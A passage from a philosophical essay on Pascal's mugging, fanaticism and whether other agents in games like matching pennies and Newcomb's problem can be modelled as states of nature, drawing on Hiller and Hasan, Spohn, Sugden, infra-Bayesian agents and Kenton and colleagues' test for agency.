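The condition is the same as for the promise. With k at 10⁻¹² and n at 100, you should pay to prevent any harm worse than losing about $500 trillion. If you would spend $10 million to save a life, that equals 50 million lives, far fewer than the 3↑↑↑↑3 the stranger is threatening. Making k smaller doesn't help much. At 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the threshold would have about 1,000 digits, but 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than a tower of four threes, which has trillions of digits.

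Your reputation also has to be very reliable. A capable person in the second row might threaten you because they wrongly think you will pay. If you refuse and they carry out the threat, you lose L. Even a tiny chance of this creates an enormous expected loss.

A selfish mugger who will never see you again has no reason to carry out his threat, since killing the simulated people wouldn't get him the five dollars. By backward induction, you can ignore him. But this reasoning works only if the mugger is a player, someone who responds to incentives. A mugger who threatens everybody and always carries out his threats is following a fixed rule, and your refusal gives him no reason to stop. He is an inert participant, in the terms used for Newcomb's predictor. A policy of refusing works well against muggers who respond to incentives, but the unbounded maximiser pays because of the tiny chance that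 she has met one who doesn't.

### What you could gain together

The threat and the promise also differ in whether there is anything to cooperate over:

| | You | The mugger |
|---|---|---|
| You never meet | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens you and you pay | −$5 | +$5 |
| He threatens you, you refuse and he carries it out | −L | 0 or less |
| He promises a prize, you pay and he delivers | V − $5 | Probably positive |
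| He promises a prize, you pay and he vanishes | −$5 | +$5 |

Neither outcome of the threat leaves you both better off than if you had never met. Paying only moves $5 from you to him. Once he has made the threat, paying may be better for both of you than having him carry it out, but he created that danger to be paid for removing it. A constrained maximiser therefore has no joint plan to take part in.

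An honest promise is different. Bostrom's mugger calls his offer foreign trade. He says Pascal's money is worth a great deal in the Seventh Dimension, where it will help a very large number of orphans, and that Pascal will get his happy days in return. If all of this were true, both sides would gain just as the driver and the hitchhiker did, and a general rule against paying strangers in alleys would make Pascal miss a good deal.

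But Pascal needs a reason to think that the mugger will do his part, and he has almost none. The driver could read the traveller's face, whereas Pascal is dealing with a man who has just tried to rob him. Hiller and Hasan argue in a footnote that someone with such extraordinary powers would be much less likely to ask for a wallet than someone without them, so the request should lower Pascal's estimate that the mugger has them. If it is 1,000 times less likely, and Pascal had put the odds at one in a trillion before the request, he should now put them at one in a quadrillion. The mugger's remark about exchange rates answers this slightly, but an opportunist would probably say the same thing.

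Pascal hands over his wallet only because he multiplies a very small probability by a very large payoff, not because of cooperative reasoning. Even a constrained maximiser wouldn't pay someone she expected to cheat her. Pascal's choice isn't evidence about the mugger's honesty, as it would be if the mugger were a near-copy of him, and nothing suggests that they are a team. If Pascal lets people find out that he pays, most of those who respond will be opportunists.

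A threat and a promise can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a stranger tells you that 3↑↑↑↑3 people are about to die in an accident he had nothing to do with, and that he can save them for $5. He is offering to help, so a policy of ignoring blackmail doesn't apply to him. Paying him may prevent as many deaths in expectation as before.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can keep his wallet without giving up expected utility or putting a limit on how much he values happiness. Their reply resembles a standard objection to Pascal's Wager, that some of the many possible gods might reward people for not believing. A stranger in the alley points out that another visitor from the Seventh Dimension might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the first one.

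The mugger protests that this is idle speculation, whereas he has given his word. The stranger answers that the mugger has only drawn attention to one remote possibility, and that for every unlikely reward Pascal might get by paying, there is an equally likely and equally large reward he might get by refusing, though he hasn't thought of it. These possible rewards cancel out, leaving only the certain loss of his wallet if he pays.

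This reasoning lets you ignore an unlikely outcome only if a matching opposite outcome cancels it out. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal still worries about the slight harm his driving might do to the climate, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better.

The reply works best when nobody has said anything to you. Hájek and Jackson suggest picking a stranger out of a crowd. There is a tiny chance he would reward you hugely for giving him your wallet, so perhaps you should hand it over. But he might equally reward you for leaving him alone, or make you miserable for bothering him, and you have no evidence for any of these.

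Once someone makes an offer, the chances of getting the prize by paying and by refusing have to match very closely to cancel out. In Bostrom's case, the chance of getting the bliss by paying was 10⁻¹⁶. If the chance of getting it by refusing were 2% lower, the difference would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. With a prize of 10¹⁸ days, paying would then gain two expected days, which is more than the wallet is worth. With a larger prize, a much smaller difference would be enough to favor paying.

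Yudkowsky had anticipated this difficulty. Infinite rewards may seem to cancel because they are all the same size, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, the tiny differences determine what you do. When a reader asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths any more likely, another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That is a weak reason to believe a man who claims to be running our universe, but it may be enough for his threat to work.

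Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, from where he stands, has no reason to think one set of possibilities is worth more overall than the other. They may be right that he can't tell which way the difference goes, and their footnote about the wallet even suggests that it might favour refusing. But their reply works only if the two probabilities are equal or very nearly so, and Pascal can't conclude that they are just because he doesn't know which is larger.

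Despite its name, the many-muggers reply also treats the problem as a single-agent one. Pascal's calculation includes the other visitors in the alley only as possible states of the world, each with a probability and a reward, and none of them responds to what he is expected to do.

### A lottery with no mugger

To separate the gamble from the mugger, suppose that a machine sells lottery tickets for $5. Each ticket has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of winning $1 quadrillion, and you have good evidence that the odds are accurate and that the machine can pay. Nobody profits from the tickets, and the prize was fixed before anyone asked about your beliefs. Suppose also that you value every dollar equally.

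A $5 ticket is worth $10 on average, so an unbounded maximiser buys it. If she buys 100 a year, she spends $500 for an average return of $1,000, the same as the person in the model who paid for promises of a quadrillion dollars, but she will almost certainly die without winning anything.

The lottery removes several reasons for refusing to pay. The machine can't raise the prize to match your doubts, its odds don't get worse if you play regularly, and buying a ticket doesn't reward dishonesty. If you would still rather keep your $5, concern about being exploited wasn't your only reason for refusing the mugger, though it may have been if you would happily buy a ticket.

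One commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* falls into the second group. He would refuse muggers who might come back for more, but he would give $5 towards a defence against what he calls "Pascal's Incoming Meteor", because paying to deflect one meteor doesn't attract others. Another commenter replies that our instincts against cheats explain why we dislike the original story, but that the problem remains even if the story has no cheat, or no one who can think.

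Hiller and Hasan's reply doesn't obviously apply to the lottery, because you have no matching chance of winning if you don't buy a ticket. They raise a related doubt about games with very long odds. Their Pascal says that if he tossed fifty heads in a row, which has about one chance in a quadrillion, he would suspect that he had gone mad or was living in a faulty simulation. With odds like these, it is hard to be confident that any machine works as described. But even if you lowered your estimate for that reason, a large enough prize could make up for it.

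The remaining puzzle is fanaticism, and philosophers disagree about how to respond to it. Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be implausibly averse to risk or have circular preferences. Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities can also be exploited, through a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

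Another difficulty is mathematical and arises even if nobody makes an offer. As a commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* notes, Peter de Blanc showed in 2007 that if you judge hypotheses by their simplicity and put no limit on utility, expected utilities generally fail to converge. The sum includes ever less likely outcomes with ever larger values, and it never settles on a number. You then can't use expected utility to compare paying with refusing or with any other action.

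In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) keeps the mugger, but this one claims no magical powers. He sits down in a pub and asks for a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act could affect what happens to humanity. It doesn't depend on his honesty, because it would be just as good if Pascal had thought of it himself. Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion because they think at least some of these tiny effects are as likely to be good as bad.

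## Whether the number of agents is a fact or a choice of model

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal treats the other visitors in the alley as possible states of the world. You can do the same with any player in any game. If you list what she might do and decide how likely each option is, you can choose the act with the highest expected utility, as in any single-agent decision problem. Theorists can also do the reverse and describe the weather as an opponent. If both redescriptions are always available, the number of agents in Newcomb's problem might depend only on how someone describes it.

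### Turning a game into a decision problem

Game theorists usually look for a "solution concept", such as Nash equilibrium, that picks out the rational ways to play a game. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, proposed that a player should instead form her own probabilities for what the others will do and maximise her expected utility. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), they hold that no standard of rationality tells her which probabilities to assign, and that whether her opponents are rational is an empirical question. On this approach, they think it matters little whether a game has two players or many, or whether one player's gain is another's loss. It matters more whether the game is repeated, presumably because earlier rounds give her evidence.

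Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982) argues for the same approach at greater length. It holds that other people are part of the outside world, so their possible acts belong among the states. We often treat people this way already, planning around most of those we deal with each day much as we plan around traffic. Spohn sees game theory as a special branch of decision theory, which begins when you try to work out other people's aims and beliefs on the assumption that they maximise expected utility too. This reverses the textbook view that a decision problem is a game with one player.

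The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information. If you know that the players are rational and expect each other to be, this should affect your probabilities. Suppose that "top" earns you 2 if the other player goes left and 0 if she goes right, while "bottom" earns you 1 if she goes left and 5 if she goes right. If you think left and right are equally likely, top is worth 1 on average and bottom is worth 3. But if you know that she gains more by going left whatever you do, you should expect her to go left, and choose top.

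Kadane and Larkey can accept this, because a player can treat her opponent's rationality as evidence like any other. To refute them, Harsanyi would need to show that rationality and the payoffs always determine the probabilities. Harsanyi made this claim in 1966, and Spohn, who quotes it, thinks it is wrong. The claim holds in the example above but fails in games as simple as matching pennies.

### What is missing from the rewritten game

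In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, uses a version with unequal prizes:

| | She plays heads | She plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| You play heads | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| You play tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let q be your probability that she plays heads. Heads is worth 2q to you and tails is worth 1 − q, so heads is the better choice if q is above 1/3. That solves the decision problem, but you still have to find q.

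Sugden notes that a weather forecaster can justify her figure from records and theory. To find q, however, you have to work out what your opponent expects you to do, as with the poker player. Playing heads makes sense for you if you think your opponent is at least 1/3 likely to play heads. She would play heads if she thought you were at least 2/3 likely to play tails. You would play tails if you thought she was at least 2/3 likely to play tails, and so on. You can construct a similar chain for any choice, so knowing that you are both rational doesn't rule out any choice, and the chain never reaches a fact you could look up. Sugden concludes that treating a rational opponent's acts as states of nature is "a fundamental error".

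This argument assumes that both players are rational, that both know this, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. Sugden adds that nobody is entitled to assume this about real people. If your opponent has played tails in nine of her last ten games, you have some evidence about q. Sugden's argument therefore counts against Harsanyi at least as much as against Kadane and Larkey, because Harsanyi wanted to derive the probabilities from rationality itself.

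Even with a real opponent, though, a single number for q leaves out how she would respond if the game changed. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player plays heads with probability 1/3, and you average 2/3. Suppose your prize for matching on heads rises from 2 to 8. If q stayed at 1/3, playing heads would now earn you 8/3 on average. But your opponent knows about the new prize, and she will play tails more often because heads has become more attractive to you. In the new equilibrium, she plays heads only 1/9 of the time, and you average 8/9. You would get the full 8/3 against a machine that always showed heads a third of the time, even though q = 1/3 described the machine and your opponent equally well before the prize changed.

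Spohn also objects to the idea that you should randomise. Whatever q is, a mixture of heads and tails can't be worth more than the better of the two. You also don't need to keep your opponent guessing in a game you play once, since she can't find out what you will do unless she has telepathy or some similar power. Spohn can still interpret the 1/3 as what each player expects of the other. He proves that if both players are rational and each knows the other's payoffs, probabilities and rationality, their expectations must form a Nash equilibrium.

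Spohn admits that it is hard to explain how the players would know each other's probabilities. He imagines a player, Charlie, who reasons that his opponent, Lucy, knows roughly what evidence he has and can therefore guess his probabilities. Charlie concludes that she must expect him to hold the equilibrium ones. Spohn finds this "a bit fishy", because Charlie would reach the same probabilities whatever his evidence was.

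The predictors in earlier sections do have something like telepathy, and against them randomising can be worthwhile. Suppose your opponent learns your probability of playing heads, p, before she moves. If p is below 1/3, she plays heads and you average 2p. If p is above 1/3, she plays tails and you average 1 − p. Both are less than the 2/3 you get by setting p at 1/3, and you get nothing if you always play heads or always play tails. You only need to know how she responds to each policy to calculate this, so you can rewrite the game as a decision problem without losing anything you need, as long as you include her response rule and it stays the same.

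### Nature as an opponent

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical problems as games against nature, in which nature gains whatever the statistician loses. This leads to the maximin rule, which selects the act whose worst possible outcome is best. In *Games Against Nature* (1954), the mathematician John Milnor compared Wald's rule with several alternatives, including one that treats every state as equally likely.

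Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Under maximin, you carry it even if the chance of rain is 1%, as you would if an opponent chose the weather after seeing your choice. A heavy raincoat is worth 9 on a wet day and 4 on a dry one. A hostile nature would send rain if you left the umbrella at home and sunshine if you wore the raincoat. Real weather doesn't do this, and you can follow maximin without believing that it does. The rule reflects your caution, or your unwillingness to guess at probabilities, and doesn't assume that nature has preferences. If nature were hostile and could see what you were wearing, weather records would show the weather changing with your choice.

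Spohn complains that followers of maximin average over some uncertainties, such as dice, and assume the worst about others, without a principle for deciding which to do. With a recent method called infra-Bayesianism, you make this distinction deliberately. You average over possibilities if you have grounds for assigning them probabilities, and plan for the worst case among the rest. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small program that works this way and learns from rewards.

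In one experiment, the program chooses repeatedly between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. An unknown process sets the exact probabilities for each choice. The program always pulls the second lever, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payout. It would keep doing this even after a long run in which the first lever paid more, because a hostile process could be luring it into switching before lowering the first lever's odds.

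Another experiment measured how many points this caution loses. In "risky" worlds, the better of two levers sometimes produces a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian program that started with a 99% probability of being in a safe one fell short of the best policy by a median of about 610 points, compared with 10 for the cautious program. A Bayesian program that started with the correct probability did just as well as the cautious one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious program fell short by about 40 points and a Bayesian program with the correct starting probability by 0.4.

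Aryal and colleagues also gave their program a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1. If the predictor's accuracy is *a* and the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). At 90% accuracy, always taking one box is worth $9 and always taking both is worth $2. The program took one box when *a* was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which matches Lewis's formula for these prizes.

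The program took one box because it compared whole policies, and the predictor's forecast depended on its policy. Planning for the worst case doesn't seem to explain this result, since the researchers told the program the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, which left no uncertainty to guard against. Aryal and colleagues say that a follower of EDT would also take one box but for the wrong reason, because EDT misrepresents what causes what. Their experiment can't show which reason is better, since both lead to the same choice.

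### Changing what an act does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is one way to decide what counts as an agent. You treat something as an agent when it is useful to explain its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an aim. Such an explanation works well for the pursuer at the river but adds little for a thermostat. What is useful also depends on what you already know. An engineer who has the plans for Newcomb's predictor can work out what it will do from its rule, while someone without the plans might do best to suppose that it wants to be right. They would classify the same predictor differently, and neither would be mistaken.

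In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that depends less on the observer. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

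Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it goes left, its chance is 30%. Now suppose researchers put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to notice, since it can't adapt to a change it has no way of discovering. If it starts going left, it is adapting its policy to the consequences and passes the test.

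You could run the same test on Newcomb's predictor. Suppose you tell the predictor that you have reversed the scoring, so that a full box now counts as predicting that you will take both. A predictor that aims to be accurate passes the test, because it will start leaving the box empty for one-boxers. One that follows Nozick's rule regardless of the consequences fails, because it will keep filling the box for them.

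Before you reversed the scoring, the two might have filled the box for exactly the same people, so you couldn't have told them apart by their records. Weber was right that a device could replace the being in his game without affecting the outcome, but this may not hold if the game changes.

The result also depends on what you include in the system. If you replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before and make a cold room colder, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Newcomb's predictor might also pass if you included an engineer who built it to make accurate forecasts, or the earlier moment when the being chose its rule. Once you have chosen the system and the moment, whether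 it would adapt is a matter of fact that you could test by experiment.

An agent in this sense needn't meet the three informal conditions for being a player, since the mouse adapts to the cheese without expecting anything of anyone. But the test does distinguish the opponent in matching pennies from the machine that showed heads a third of the time, because only the opponent changed how she played when the larger prize changed what her choices were likely to earn her.

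### Predictors that maximise nothing

You can't always model a predictor as a player by inferring its preferences from its behaviour. Suppose a predictor accurately detects your probability of taking one box and fills the second box only if that probability is between 40% and 60%. Suppose also that its utility depends only on what is in the box and what you take. It leaves the box empty for people who are certain to take one box and for people who are certain to take both, so it can't gain by filling the box in either case. Its expected gain from filling the box for someone who randomises is a weighted average of those two gains, so it can't be positive either. The predictor could fill the box only if it were indifferent, and then it would have no reason to treat the middle group differently.

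Nozick's being leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. A utility function of this kind fits that rule only if the being is exactly indifferent about whether someone certain to take one box finds the million. If it gained even slightly by filling the box for that person, it would also gain by filling it for someone who randomised but was close enough to certain to take one box.

You could say that anything values following its rule for its own sake, including the rock in the pipe. Saying this about the predictor would avoid these results, but it wouldn't help you work out what the predictor would do if its circumstances changed. You can also respond to the first predictor without assigning it a utility function. If you take both boxes 60% of the time, it fills the second box and you average $1,000,600.

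### What a causal diagram has to show

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, argues that disputes over Newcomb's problem persist partly because people leave its causal structure vague. Sjölander draws that structure as a diagram, with arrows for influences between your background traits, the decision theory you follow, your beliefs about the problem, the prediction, your act and your winnings. The diagram has no arrow from your act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first, and none from the prediction to your act, because you don't know the prediction. The predictor appears only as an equation for the prediction.

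The most important arrow runs from your decision theory to the prediction. Sjölander imagines a government that could get everyone to follow the same theory, and asks which one would earn people the most. Suppose the predictor is accurate enough that followers of EDT take one box, while followers of CDT take both. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. With the usual prizes, the average advantage of EDT is:

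1,000,000Δ − 1,000

EDT therefore earns more if Δ is above 0.001. A predictor that looks only at your age and sex can't detect a change in your decision theory, so Δ is 0 and CDT earns $1,000 more. If it also monitors your eye movements and brain activity, Δ might be 0.5, and EDT would earn $499,000 more. Both predictors could have had the same record before the government stepped in, as long as age and sex predicted well enough which theory people followed.

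This tells the government which theory to teach. It doesn't tell someone already standing in front of the boxes what to take. Different pieces of advice depend on different features of the diagram:

| What the diagram has to show | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Whether your act influences the prediction or the contents of the box | Whether CDT can recommend one box |
| Whether something influences both your act and the prediction, and how strongly | Whether your act is good enough evidence for EDT to recommend one box |
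| Whether your decision theory or policy influences the prediction | Whether it pays to be someone who takes one box |
| Whether the predictor would change its rule if the effects of its acts changed | Whether you can take its rule as given when the game changes |

Sjölander's agents act independently of each other, and the paper leaves their interaction to future work. The last feature in the table comes from Kenton and colleagues, who add a second layer to their diagrams for the rules behind each event. An arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing a direction means that the mouse would choose differently if the cheese moved.

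In matching pennies, the arrows between the two players' rules run both ways, because each player would play differently if the other did. Kenton and colleagues allow such loops between rules, though not between the events themselves, and the search for q followed one of these loops. If a predictor follows a fixed rule, the only arrow between the two rules runs from its rule to yours, so you can work out your best policy without following a loop.
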